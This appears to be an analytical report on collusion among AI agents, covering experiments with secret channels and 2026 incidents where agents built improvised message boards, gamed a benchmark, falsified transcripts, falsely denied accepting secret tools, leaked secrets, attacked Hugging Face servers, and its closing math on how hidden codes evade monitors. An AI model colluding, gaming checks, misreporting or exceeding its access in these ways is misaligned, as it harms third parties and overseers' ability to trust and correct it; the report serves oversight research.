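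δᵢ = (the most agent i could have earned, given what the others did) − (what it earned).

A coalition's advantage is the average regret of the agents outside it minus the average regret of its members. If two colluders each fall 1 point short and the rest of the team falls 3 points short, the coalition's advantage is 2 points. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 read the agents' messages and score them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

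In the main test, two members of a team had a secret channel as well as the public one, and the researchers compared this team with one that had only the public channel. When they told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, 15 of 19 models gained an advantage. If the set-up had made no difference, at least that many would have gained one only about 1% of the time. The judge's score also rose by at least a point for 15 models.

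But the agents' messages did not reliably predict their actions. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the rise in the judge's score and the rise in advantage was −0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small. Some agents planned to collude but then often picked ordinary actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Other pairs gained an advantage while their messages looked innocent. A monitor that read every message would flag some plans that the agents didn't carry out and miss some of the gains, even though no agent had used a code.

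Collusion can be just as hard to detect from the team's overall result. In the hospital task, one agent controls the shared resources. When a coalition included that agent and was told to favour itself, the team's overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as without collusion. Overall regret rose noticeably, to between 0.16 and 0.3, only when the researchers told the coalition to harm the team even at its own expense. Coalitions without the resource agent had fewer options and were less successful.

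Colluders also interfered with each other. Nakamura and colleagues had them try three ways of influencing their teammates in the software task. Presenting a bad choice as helpful worked most consistently. Claiming authority or trading favours sometimes backfired, and in the worst cases the coalition's regret rose to more than two and a half times its level without persuasion. This happened because the colluders had all chosen the same attractive task. Copies of a model have the same difficulty when they need to make different choices.

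### Agents with a private channel and no instructions

Nakamura and colleagues also gave pairs of agents the secret channel without telling them to favour themselves. The researchers report "unprompted collusion" in most models, but the evidence for it is thin. The pair gained an advantage in 11 of the 19 models, and a result at least that high would occur about a third of the time if the channel had no effect. The judge's score rose by a point or more in only two models. In the example message they print, one agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests that its partner take a different one to avoid duplicating work, which is what the team's designers would have wanted. An extra channel also lets a pair say more, and Nakamura and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate this benefit from the effect of secrecy.

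*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) makes the decision to collude explicit. Four agents play a game, and one is offered a secret tool, which it can refuse without penalty. If it accepts, it chooses a partner, and the tool works only if the partner also agrees. The tool is either a private message channel or a private hint about how to play, and the standard offer describes it as secret and unfair to the other players. The game is either Liar's Bar, a card game in which players bluff and challenge one another's claims, or Cleanup, in which players collect apples but must also keep a shared river clean, or the apples stop growing.

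Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. But when Zeng and Rudzicz left out the words about unfairness and offered the same private access, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and Claude accepted it every time. When the offer raised ethical concerns about using the tool, none of the larger models accepted more than 16% of the time.

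The agents' willingness to accept the tool is only partly explained by the standard offer, which presents the tool as coming from the game's designer. An agent could reasonably take such an offer as part of the game and see accepting it as consistent with the designer's wishes. But when the researchers stopped attributing the tool to the designer, all ten models still accepted the hint every time, and eight of them accepted the channel at least 96% of the time. For the channel, GPT-4.1 dropped to 52% and the smallest Qwen model to zero.

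The neutral offer has a different weakness, since an agent told nothing about unfairness may see no reason to refuse. Zeng and Rudzicz answer that, under the same neutral wording, Qwen and Claude accepted harmless analysis and guidance tools at most 37% of the time. The two models were therefore not agreeing to every offer, but this doesn't show that they understood the private tools as a way to cheat.

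An agent that is willing to collude also needs a partner that agrees. GPT-4.1 accepted the hint every time it was offered, but it picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude always refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's proposals led to an alliance.

To see how agents use the tools, Zeng and Rudzicz ran full games with four small open models from 2024. The hint in Liar's Bar was an instruction to partners not to challenge each other, so agents that followed it were again acting on instructions. With the channel, agents decided for themselves what to write. They exchanged 1,869 messages in 31 games. About 80% of the messages revealed the sender's cards, and about 74% contained a pact not to challenge each other. The partners' challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from 10 to 32 points per game.

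The agents wrote all this plainly enough for the researchers to count it. They had no reason to disguise it, because the other players could not see the channel and nobody had told the agents that a monitor was reading it. Their plain wording is therefore no evidence that they would write plainly if they knew they were being monitored.

### A cheat that spread through a shared library

In a Google DeepMind study of September 2026, researchers gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 mathematical conjectures to see how a large group would collaborate. The agents had to prove them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The rules allowed the agents to talk but forbade cheating. They had a public board, direct messages and a shared library, where the system added every proof the automatic grader accepted so that all the agents could study it. The Next Web's *100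 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* gives the fuller press account.

The agents proved 37 of the conjectures honestly in the first hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader that let it change what a theorem meant, making an unsolved conjecture trivially true. Within half an hour, agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Other agents had found the false proofs in the library, worked out the method and copied it.

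| What the agents did | Share |
|---|---|
| Cheated without hesitation | 9% |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Objected, audited or reported | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

The cheating agents were rivals, because each problem closed as soon as one agent had an accepted solution. They coordinated only in a loose sense, each copying a method that had worked for another, and didn't need to agree on anything. This still had the effect a developer would fear from collusion, since a single discovery corrupted the rest of the test.

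The objectors used the same channels as the cheaters. One agent checked the proofs in the library and warned three others directly. Another confirmed that the flaw worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning and filed a bug report. Some boycotted the task or demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheaters. Their formal complaints went to an address the agents believed would reach the organisers, but nobody was monitoring it during the run. The cheating was recorded in readable form and agents had reported it, but no person intervened before the problems ran out.

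According to The Next Web, the behaviour recurred in independent runs. However, all the agents ran on the same model, and the rule that closed each problem after the first accepted answer put honest agents at a growing disadvantage. The 14% figure is therefore specific to this contest and is not a general rate at which agents cheat.

### Whether closing channels creates hidden ones

In a passage that The Indian Express quotes, the DeepMind researchers write that depriving agents of legitimate channels "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels". They recommend giving agents attractive channels that people can audit.

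The experiment cannot establish this, because every agent had permitted channels. A proper test would compare groups with and without permitted channels, give both a possible back-channel, and count how many agents in each group used it.

The OpenAI incidents that the researchers cite show that some agents find a channel when they lack one. For example, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports that the agents that posted on the German wiki were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. These incidents don't show how often this happens, because agents that stay isolated don't make the news. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched in the July 2026 experiments never joined the message board, though many of them may never have had the opportunity.

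There is also some evidence that agents will use a private channel even when they have a permitted one. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiment, pairs of agents could already talk on the public channel, and those instructed to favour themselves still used the secret one to plan against their teammates. But the researchers gave them the secret channel, and an agent that had to find or build its own might not bother if it could already talk to its colleagues.

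The evidence suggests that permitted channels make misconduct easier to reconstruct, because the developer knows where to look. DeepMind's researchers, for example, could read both the false proofs and the complaints afterwards. It is still unknown whether permitted channels also make agents less likely to build hidden ones.

### Strangers who offer help in exchange for a secret

The American company AE Studio tested whether agents would break a rule to join a group that already existed. In the test, as TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* describes it, nine coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service. Each had a secret token and explicit instructions not to share it. A forum with 24 other agents held the solution, but newcomers had to post their tokens and run an untrusted set-up script to get it.

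| | Posted the token | Ran the script |
|---|---|---|
| Forum with the swarm, 181 runs | 15% | 24% |
| Ordinary forum | 2% | 0% |

Nobody told the coding agents to collude, but the researchers arranged for other agents to invite them. The trials therefore measure how often agents accept an invitation to collude, not how often they seek out partners. It is also unclear from the press accounts whether the ordinary forum included a request for a token. If it didn't, some of the difference comes from that request rather than from the presence of a crowd.

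ETV Bharat's *AI Agents Security Risk* (2026) reproduces a post on X about 49 further runs in which the agents found only notes that others had left behind. Most opened the forum and 59% signed up, but only three (6%) posted the token and five (10%) ran the script. These last two rates are well below those with the swarm present, though the numbers are small.

Agents complied more often under pressure. When the researchers told them that this was their last attempt and that they would be replaced if they failed, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% without the threat. The choice of model mattered even more. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, two cheaper open models, accounted for much of the leaking. The 15% is an average over models that behave very differently, so a different mix of models would change it.

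### Whether being watched deters agents

Zeng and Rudzicz tested deterrence directly on four newer models. Before some of the offers, they told the agent that an outside evaluator could inspect its decision. Before others, they used the same sentence with "cannot" in place of "can". Each figure below comes from 50 offers, ten in each of five wordings:

| Model and offer | Accepted, no mention of an evaluator | Accepted, evaluator can inspect | Accepted, evaluator cannot inspect |
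|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hint described as unfair | 68% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5, hint described as unfair | 28% | 2% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5, channel described as unfair | 100% | 20% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5, hint described neutrally | 100% | 22% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, channel described neutrally | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, either tool described neutrally | 100% | 100% | 100% |

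In the first four rows, agents accepted less often when they believed someone could check. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depended heavily on the wording. Opus 5's 20%, for example, comes from one wording in which it always accepted and four in which it never did. Sonnet 5 seems to have reacted to the mention of an evaluator, since it refused even when the evaluator could not see its decision.

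The last row matters most for oversight. When the offer did not mention unfairness, the two OpenAI models accepted every time, whether or not anyone could see them do it. Most likely, they did not recognise the arrangement as misconduct. If so, observation can deter only what an agent recognises as misconduct, and someone who wanted agents to collude would have no reason to describe the arrangement as unfair.

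Observation also stops deterring agents if nobody acts on it. DeepMind's agents had read that the system would detect any attempt to bypass verification and give it no credit. One of the agents that cheated after first refusing had seen others get away with it and concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Motwani and colleagues' model predicts this, because agents in it lose nothing by colluding openly when nobody punishes them.

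### Whether agents admit it when asked

Few of AE Studio's agents volunteered what they had done, but nearly all of them admitted it in answer to a direct question:

| What the agent had done | Cases | Told the user unprompted | Admitted it when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted the secret token | 43 | 8 (19%) | 43 (100%) |
| Ran the untrusted script | 117 | 15 (13%) | 109 (93%) |

These counts must cover more than the 181 swarm runs, since 15% of 181 is about 27 leaked tokens. Even if all 43 cases were independent, 43 admissions out of 43 would be compatible with a true denial rate of up to about 7%. The admissions also come largely from the few cheap models that did much of the leaking. They give a developer little evidence of how GPT-6.1-Sol would answer, because it had nothing to admit.

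Zeng and Rudzicz got a less reassuring result. They asked agents that had accepted a tool under the neutral offer to report to an observer whether they had accepted it. Some agents read that the observer could check the record, while others read that the observer would see only their report. Nobody told the agents to conceal anything.

Across 456 reports, the agents falsely denied having accepted the tool 72 times, and in 65 of those cases the agent also kept it. The published rates imply that 70 of the denials came from the 228 reports the observer could not check, and two from the 228 the observer could. Threatening to deduct points if an agent was found to have accepted the tool had no consistent effect.

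When the observer could see only the report, Claude Sonnet 5 denied having accepted the secret tool all 48 times, while Claude Opus 5 never denied it. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 denied it in 22 of 120 reports, or 18%. Sonnet 5 also usually denied having accepted fair tools that were open to every player, so its denials may have little to do with hiding collusion. The two OpenAI models denied only the secret tools, which looks more selective, but they had accepted just 13 fair tools between them.

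Liar's Bar may have encouraged the lies, because the game rewards bluffing and an agent may treat a public statement made during play as another move. AE Studio's agents were answering their own users about a finished job. A developer questioning its agents is closer to the AE Studio case, but an agent that expects punishment for a serious breach may have as much reason to lie as one playing Liar's Bar.

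Questioning agents takes little enough effort to do after every run, and the results suggest asking a specific question. AE Studio's agents admitted particular acts when asked about what had happened, whereas relying on them to volunteer this would have missed more than four fifths of the leaks. But the developer has to know enough to ask, and should keep records to check the answer against. Zeng and Rudzicz's agents almost never lied when they believed the person asking could see such a record.

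## What agents did in the incidents of 2026

Researchers set up the channels or arranged the invitations in the experiments, but in the incidents of 2026 agents found places to communicate that their developer had not intended them to use. The two best-documented cases involve OpenAI's internal message board and the German wiki.

### How the message board began

The board grew out of tasks that agents could not do. OpenAI traces it to training runs in May. On May 12, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note in the store where agents get software packages: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents exploring the store began to find such notes and add their own. They didn't need to exploit a security flaw, because OpenAI had given them a shared login to the store.

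By May 26, agents had used information from the notes to reach the internet, and a month later some had administrator rights over the store. On July 4, their heavy use crashed it. OpenAI took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and switched to a fresh copy on July 6, which erased every message. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and the earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined started at about 21:00 UTC that day. By 17:00 the next day, agents were exchanging messages through the new store.

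Most of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use, so erasing the messages did not change what the model had learned. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents passing on data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

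The agents also needed little help to find one another. About 95% of those in the attack ran on the same model, many had similar impossible tasks, and the store was one of the few services they could all reach. About five hours after the first messages, one agent set up the main board without knowing that others were already writing elsewhere in the store. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. The store worked much like a focal point, because similar agents with similar problems looked in the same place and could then coordinate in plain words.

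### From cheating on a test to attacking a company

The July agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent attacks a program through one specified flaw and proves it succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

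Within an hour of the main board's first message, an agent suggested that the flags could be computed instead of captured, and another later confirmed it. The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have passed by submitting the computed flags.

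Wijk and colleagues describe agents organising this work into teams with owners, deadlines and vetoes, although these arrangements sometimes broke down. One long-running agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Agents with little time left volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs. Some left behind a script to report on the scorer after the agent had shut down, and one of these scripts revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. Wijk and colleagues judge that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have achieved such results alone.

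The attack on Hugging Face began as a search for more information about the scorer. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose data it should have protected. After another agent repeated this and posted the method, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined in, and about 700 took part overall. OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

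Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the agents' runs, but do not know which process it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. In DeepMind's study, about a quarter of the agents objected, audited or reported, but those agents had an address where they could send complaints. Some of OpenAI's agents remarked that they had nobody to tell, and they didn't look for a way to tell anyone.

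### What the messages looked like

An agent posted on the main board by creating a folder in the store and using the message as the folder's name. Most names began with "zz", followed by a label such as ASK, ANSWER or OFFER, and often the names of the sender and recipient. The first message was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent had taken the name PHASEONE from its task. NO_CONSUMER meant that nothing in the target program used the output of the flaw, and SEEK_IDEA was a request for ideas.

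Wijk and colleagues sorted the board's entries for July 7 to 13 with a program that looked for such labels:

| Kind of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination, such as claims on shared equipment | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |
| Files | 5,161, in 972,978 fragments |
| Unclassified entries | 75,169 |

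Files account for most of the entries because agents had to cut each file into hundreds or thousands of fragments. They generally wrote the fragments in Base64, which anyone can decode without a key. The investigators identified 5,855 files in the full record, which runs to July 19, and decoded 4,489 of them. Most of the others had arrived damaged or incomplete. They suspect that most of the unclassified entries are also pieces of files.

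Late in the incident, the agents began using cryptography to prove who had written a message. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Other agents then started signing important messages. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check against a published key. Signing a message leaves its text readable. At least 19 agents published keys that day, and together they sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

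The signatures show that these agents could set up keys and agree on how to use them. They could probably have encrypted the board too, but that would have shut out newcomers, whose help they wanted. They did encrypt some stolen material. OpenAI describes one agent that encrypted a 16-megabyte private archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public page on Hugging Face. Anyone could see that the files were there, so this was encryption without steganography.

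In another case, an agent had a website return data as an image and then decoded the image. This looks more like steganography, but the agent was getting around a restriction on network access, and the image did not have to look innocent to anyone.

### What the agents hid, and from whom

The agents tried hardest to hide things from the scorer that did not exist. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in altering those transcripts. They altered 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%, by interfering with the software that carries out an agent's commands.

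The falsified parts that the investigators found were obvious tests, such as replacing one printed word with another. The steps the agents took to prepare a falsification still appeared in the transcript. Many agents wanted to delete the evidence that they had seen a computed flag, but the investigators found no case in which one succeeded.

The two reports differ on how far this tampering reached. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false results in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different record from those transcripts, but neither report says that they do. A developer that relies on transcripts needs to know whether agents can change the copy its monitors read.

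The agents also frequently reasoned about getting past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face. These efforts were mostly short-sighted. For example, when a scanner rejected a file for containing a password, an agent looked for a way to disguise the password and continue.

Reasoning about how to deceive people was rare and weak. The clearest examples concern Hugging Face's staff. One agent submitted malicious code with a title and description presenting it as a temporary diagnostic test. The innocent description was close to a cover message because it was meant to stop a reader from looking further, but it did not carry a hidden message to another agent. Another agent considered keeping a method off the board for a while, partly to avoid a fix that would have stopped the method from working.

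Wijk and colleagues also looked for agents that manipulated their own chain of thought to fool the scorer, and found none. This is surprising, because a scorer that read full transcripts could have read the reasoning too. One agent wondered whether anybody logged its thoughts. The agents wrote openly about their plans to deceive, so the investigators could tell whom the agents were trying to fool.

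So how much the agents hid depended on who they thought was checking. They did difficult technical work to deceive an imaginary reader, but posted their plans in plain words on a board that OpenAI could have opened.

### The warnings that OpenAI had

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they attacked Hugging Face, and one more before it connected the attack with its own agents. Its report gives this sequence:

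| Date | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The board stayed in use |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to an evaluation whose agents were using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
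| July 4 to 5 | The store crashed, and responders found that someone had taken over its administration | It replaced the store and resumed evaluations on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken in | It asked the next day, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached its data |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual requests from accounts linked to the store | It investigated, stopped the evaluation and traced the attack to its agents on July 20 |

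The failure in June came at acting, the last step after recording, reading and understanding. The responders knew that agents were using the store to communicate but let them continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp the board's significance in early July. A hidden code would have given the agents little extra protection, because the people who found the board did not stop it.

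After the restart, the store recorded the new messages, but no one at OpenAI appears to have read them in time. Almost 60 hours passed between the first known message on July 8 and the first successful use of a malicious file against Hugging Face on July 11. A monitor that read the board during those hours would have found agents openly discussing how to cheat and, from July 10, the stolen credentials.

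The alerts came mainly from the agents' actions. The agents scanned a network, overloaded a server and made unusual requests, all of which would have looked the same if their messages had been in code. Hugging Face also noticed the break-in without seeing the board. An attack on this scale is therefore hard to keep secret just by hiding messages. A smaller plan without a break-in or heavy traffic might not set off alerts like these.

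The board also helped later agents that had not taken part in the original conversations. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator rights. Another group of agents rediscovered the board after July 13 and copied its system of signatures. Agents that never run at the same time can thus coordinate through records that nobody removes.

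### The German wiki

The wiki was almost abandoned when the agents found it. People had edited it only about 20 times in ten years. Agents posted there about 18,000 times under more than 3,700 names, according to a September 4, 2026 report by collusion.wiki. The number of agents is uncertain because one agent could use several names.

The agents were answering timed questions that required looking things up online. They had plenty of time for the first question in a series, but sometimes only about a minute for each later one. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an agent that found those answers on the wiki could prepare. The agents wrote to the wiki through access that was apparently meant to be read-only.

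The first posts appeared on May 24 and were mostly lists of useful links. On June 2, according to Willison, a human moderator cleaned up what looked like spam. Two weeks later, the agents began to address one another directly, and they made about 13,000 edits over the following week. They exchanged answers and ways to get around network restrictions. An agent posted one such method on June 20, and 14 minutes later another agent claimed that it had worked.

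They also tried to keep their pages from being deleted. On June 19, an agent noticed that the site's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it saved a copy under a name beginning with ZZZ, which the administrator would reach last. The copy was still public and readable. Like the agents on OpenAI's internal board, this one was dealing with an obstacle and did not try to disguise its writing as something else.

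Several pieces of evidence, some stronger than others, suggest that these were OpenAI's agents. Many of the agents used names that included "OpenAI", but anyone could have chosen such a name. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses, but so do many other companies. Soon after an edit, the same page usually received a visit from an address that OpenAI lists as ChatGPT's tool for fetching web pages, which is stronger evidence. The scale of the activity also suggests a developer running its own models.

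On September 5, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki, pledges more transparency*, 2026). It called for wider disclosure of such behaviour and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting it. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the activity. A spokesperson had earlier said that the wiki was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and denied that the company's legal team had discouraged an investigation, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*.

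Somebody at OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki by late June. The first visits from addresses linked to the company came on June 21, and the agents almost completely stopped editing the next day. collusion.wiki infers that OpenAI probably intervened. If so, the company read and understood the messages within a month of the first post, but its response was only partial. A few more edits followed on July 1 and 2, and other OpenAI agents were using the internal board throughout this time. What first drew the company's attention to the wiki is not public.

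The posts were public throughout, but few outsiders had a reason to visit the site, and the moderator who did took them for spam. Outsiders learned what had happened only because Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. Reuters reports that they found the posts in late August, about three months after the first post and two months after the agents had mostly stopped.

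### Further sites

More discoveries followed within days, because people now knew from the wiki what to look for. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published posts to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. He belongs to a volunteer group that says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of these finds are a handful of posts. Many lack independent confirmation, and the volunteers usually can't tell which company ran the agents.

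Other counts are similar. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) counts more than ten previously undisclosed sites, based on six independent investigations, and notes that the behaviour did not amount to hacking. Reuters found that most of the sites were obscure, including a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher in Massachusetts set up in 2008 and a hobbyist site about text-editing software.

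When Axios published its article on September 10, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. It had promised that in the coming weeks it would publish a framework for disclosing similar events.

### The limits of the investigations

Most of what is known about the agents' reasoning comes from Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI limited their study to the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost all the material they reviewed dates from July 7 or later. Their remit did not cover the boards in May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or the company's response. They could not query the internal model that carried out most of the attack.

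OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues write that, except where they note it, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. It let them quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning verbatim, so they paraphrased others. They accepted free computing credits but no other payment. They also disclose a conflict of interest. They wanted developers to keep inviting outside investigators, and this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

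Wijk and colleagues had too much material for three people to read, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts and choose passages for them to inspect. This cost about $400,000 in computing credits. The analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. Other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the analysis agents lied, but weren't confident they would have noticed a lie.

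More data changed the findings considerably. The transcripts available on the second visit covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators discovered that agents had falsified parts of the transcripts only on the third visit, when they had more than 90%. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsifications, although they were crude and the agents had written about them openly.

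### Could the agents also have used hidden messages?

The incidents show that hundreds of agents can coordinate without steganography if they have a shared place to write and nobody reads their messages in time or acts on them.

The investigations were not designed to find hidden messages. Wijk and colleagues worked with about 1.2 million entries that began with "zz", the prefix the agents used for open messages. The investigators and an OpenAI researcher confirmed that the store's other 18.8 million entries did not look like deliberate communication, but a well-hidden message wouldn't either. They also found most of the transcripts by searching for the board's name and the "zz" prefix, so the search could have missed an agent that used only some other channel.

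They ran twelve searches of the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour. One search, for communication away from the main board, found several other places where agents had exchanged information. None of the searches specifically tested whether ordinary-looking text contained a code.

There is still some evidence against widespread hidden messages on the internal board. The investigators had the agents' raw reasoning, in which the agents openly discussed far more incriminating plans. Encoding messages takes thought, and Karpov's experiments suggest that models are poor at hiding that kind of thinking. If many agents had been encoding messages, some would probably have mentioned it in their reasoning, and one of the searches might have found it. This argument doesn't apply to the wiki, because the outside researchers had the posts but not the agents' reasoning.

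The wider record of incidents has a selection effect, since the cases that people find are the ones that are easy to find. Let N_p and N_h be the true numbers of plain and hidden cases, and d_p and d_h the chances that somebody discovers a case of each kind. The expected share of plain cases among those discovered is then about

N_p · d_p / (N_p · d_p + N_h · d_h).

As an invented example, suppose plain and hidden cases are equally common, and people discover half of the plain ones but only 1% of the hidden ones. About 98% of the discovered cases would then be plain. If investigators discovered fifteen independent cases, there would be a 74% chance that all of them were plain, compared with 100% if no hidden cases existed. Fifteen plain cases would therefore be only weak evidence against hidden cases being common. The real sites are also not independent, since many of them may come from the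 same group of agents.

The way volunteers found the later sites makes the effect stronger. They searched for strange names and repeated phrases, which could only turn up agents that wrote like the ones already known. Agents that posted ordinary-looking comments under ordinary names would have gone unnoticed, even if they used a simple code that a careful reader could have broken.

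## How much gets read, and what reading more would catch

Whether a developer discovers a group of colluding agents depends on how many transcripts the group leaves, how many the developer reads, and how often a reader recognises what is in them. Suppose the group leaves k transcripts with signs of collusion. The developer reads a random share f of all transcripts, and a reader (a person or a model) who opens a colluding one recognises it with probability d. The chance of catching any particular transcript is then f·d, and the chance of missing it is 1 − f·d. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all k is (1 − f·d)^k, so the chance of catching at least one is

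P = 1 − (1 − f·d)^k.

If the developer reads 1% of transcripts and readers recognise 80% of the colluding ones they open, the developer has a 7.7% chance of catching a group with ten transcripts and a 99.6% chance of catching one with 700, about the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Better decoding would do little to help the developer catch the smaller group. A perfect reader, with d = 1, would raise the chance of catching it only from 7.7% to 9.6%, while reading 5% of transcripts with the original reader would raise it to 34%. When P is small, it is roughly k·f·d, so doubling f has the same effect as doubling d. But d can rise only by a quarter from 0.8, while the developer could read a hundred times as much. Once the developer reads everything, only a higher d can raise P further. With f = 1 and d = 0.02, the developer catches the group of ten 18% of the time, whereas a reader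 with d = 0.8 would almost certainly catch it.

The next table assumes that a hidden code cuts d from 0.8 to 0.02:

| Share read | 10 transcripts, plain | 10 transcripts, hidden | 700 transcripts, plain | 700 transcripts, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 0.2% | 99.6% | 13% |
| 10% | 57% | 2% | almost 100% | 75% |
| 100% | almost 100% | 18% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

For the group of ten, the code lowers the risk of detection by less than 8 percentage points when the developer reads 1% and by 82 points when it reads everything. Steganography therefore helps a small group more as the developer reads more. The large group benefits most from the code when the developer reads little, because with full reading, 700 small chances of detection add up to near certainty. The result for the large group depends heavily on the misses being independent.

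To detect collusion, a monitor must also flag colluding transcripts more often than innocent ones. If it flags 2% of both, it will raise an alarm about 18% of groups of ten transcripts, whether or not they are colluding, so its alarms are no evidence of who is colluding.

The formula suggests that light reading could have exposed the message board of July 2026. According to Wijk and colleagues, 53 agents had posted on the main board three hours after its first message and 76 after six hours, and 533 were active when the attack on Hugging Face took off. With f = 1% and d = 0.8, the chance of catching at least one agent would have been 35%, 46% and 99% at those three points, assuming somebody read the sampled transcripts as the agents wrote them. A reader would have easily recognized what was happening, since agents often wrote in their reasoning that they had found a message board.

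### When one miss predicts the next

A monitor that doesn't know a code may miss it every time. In the extreme case, the monitor either recognises the code wherever it appears, with probability d, or never recognises it. The formula then becomes

P = d · [1 − (1 − f)^k].

If every transcript is read and d = 0.02, the chance of detection is 2%, whether there are ten transcripts or 700. The change makes little difference when messages are plain and few transcripts are read. With f = 1%, d = 0.8 and ten transcripts, the chance is 7.6% instead of 7.7%.

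Reading more would probably help less with hidden codes than with ordinary oversights. In Pandey and colleagues' experiment, seeing 16 messages together helped a monitor that knew the sender's rule, but general-purpose monitors stayed near chance.

A second monitor helps only if it detects cases the first one misses. If two monitors each detect half of all cases, together they detect 75% if their misses are independent, but only 50% if they miss the same cases. An OpenAI researcher has said that the company reads each run of its internal coding agents several times with different monitors, including older models. How much these monitors' misses overlap is not public.

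The formula is also inaccurate when the developer reads some kinds of transcripts more than others. Suppose half of a developer's agents write code and half take part in research experiments, and the developer reads every coding transcript but no research transcripts. Overall coverage is 50%, so the formula gives a 99.4% chance of catching a group of ten, but the actual chance is zero if all ten are in the research half.

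Reading some transcripts more than others can also help the developer. In the July evaluation, the 198 tasks (out of 898) that no model had ever solved accounted for 93% of those discussed on the board. If a developer read 1% of all transcripts and chose them only from those tasks, it would read about 4.5% of the tasks' transcripts, assuming equal numbers of runs per task. If 93% of colluding agents had such tasks, the chance of catching a group of ten would rise from 7.7% to about 29%. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board, so the longest runs would also be worth reading. A developer can identify both kinds of run before it opens a transcript.

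### How much developers read

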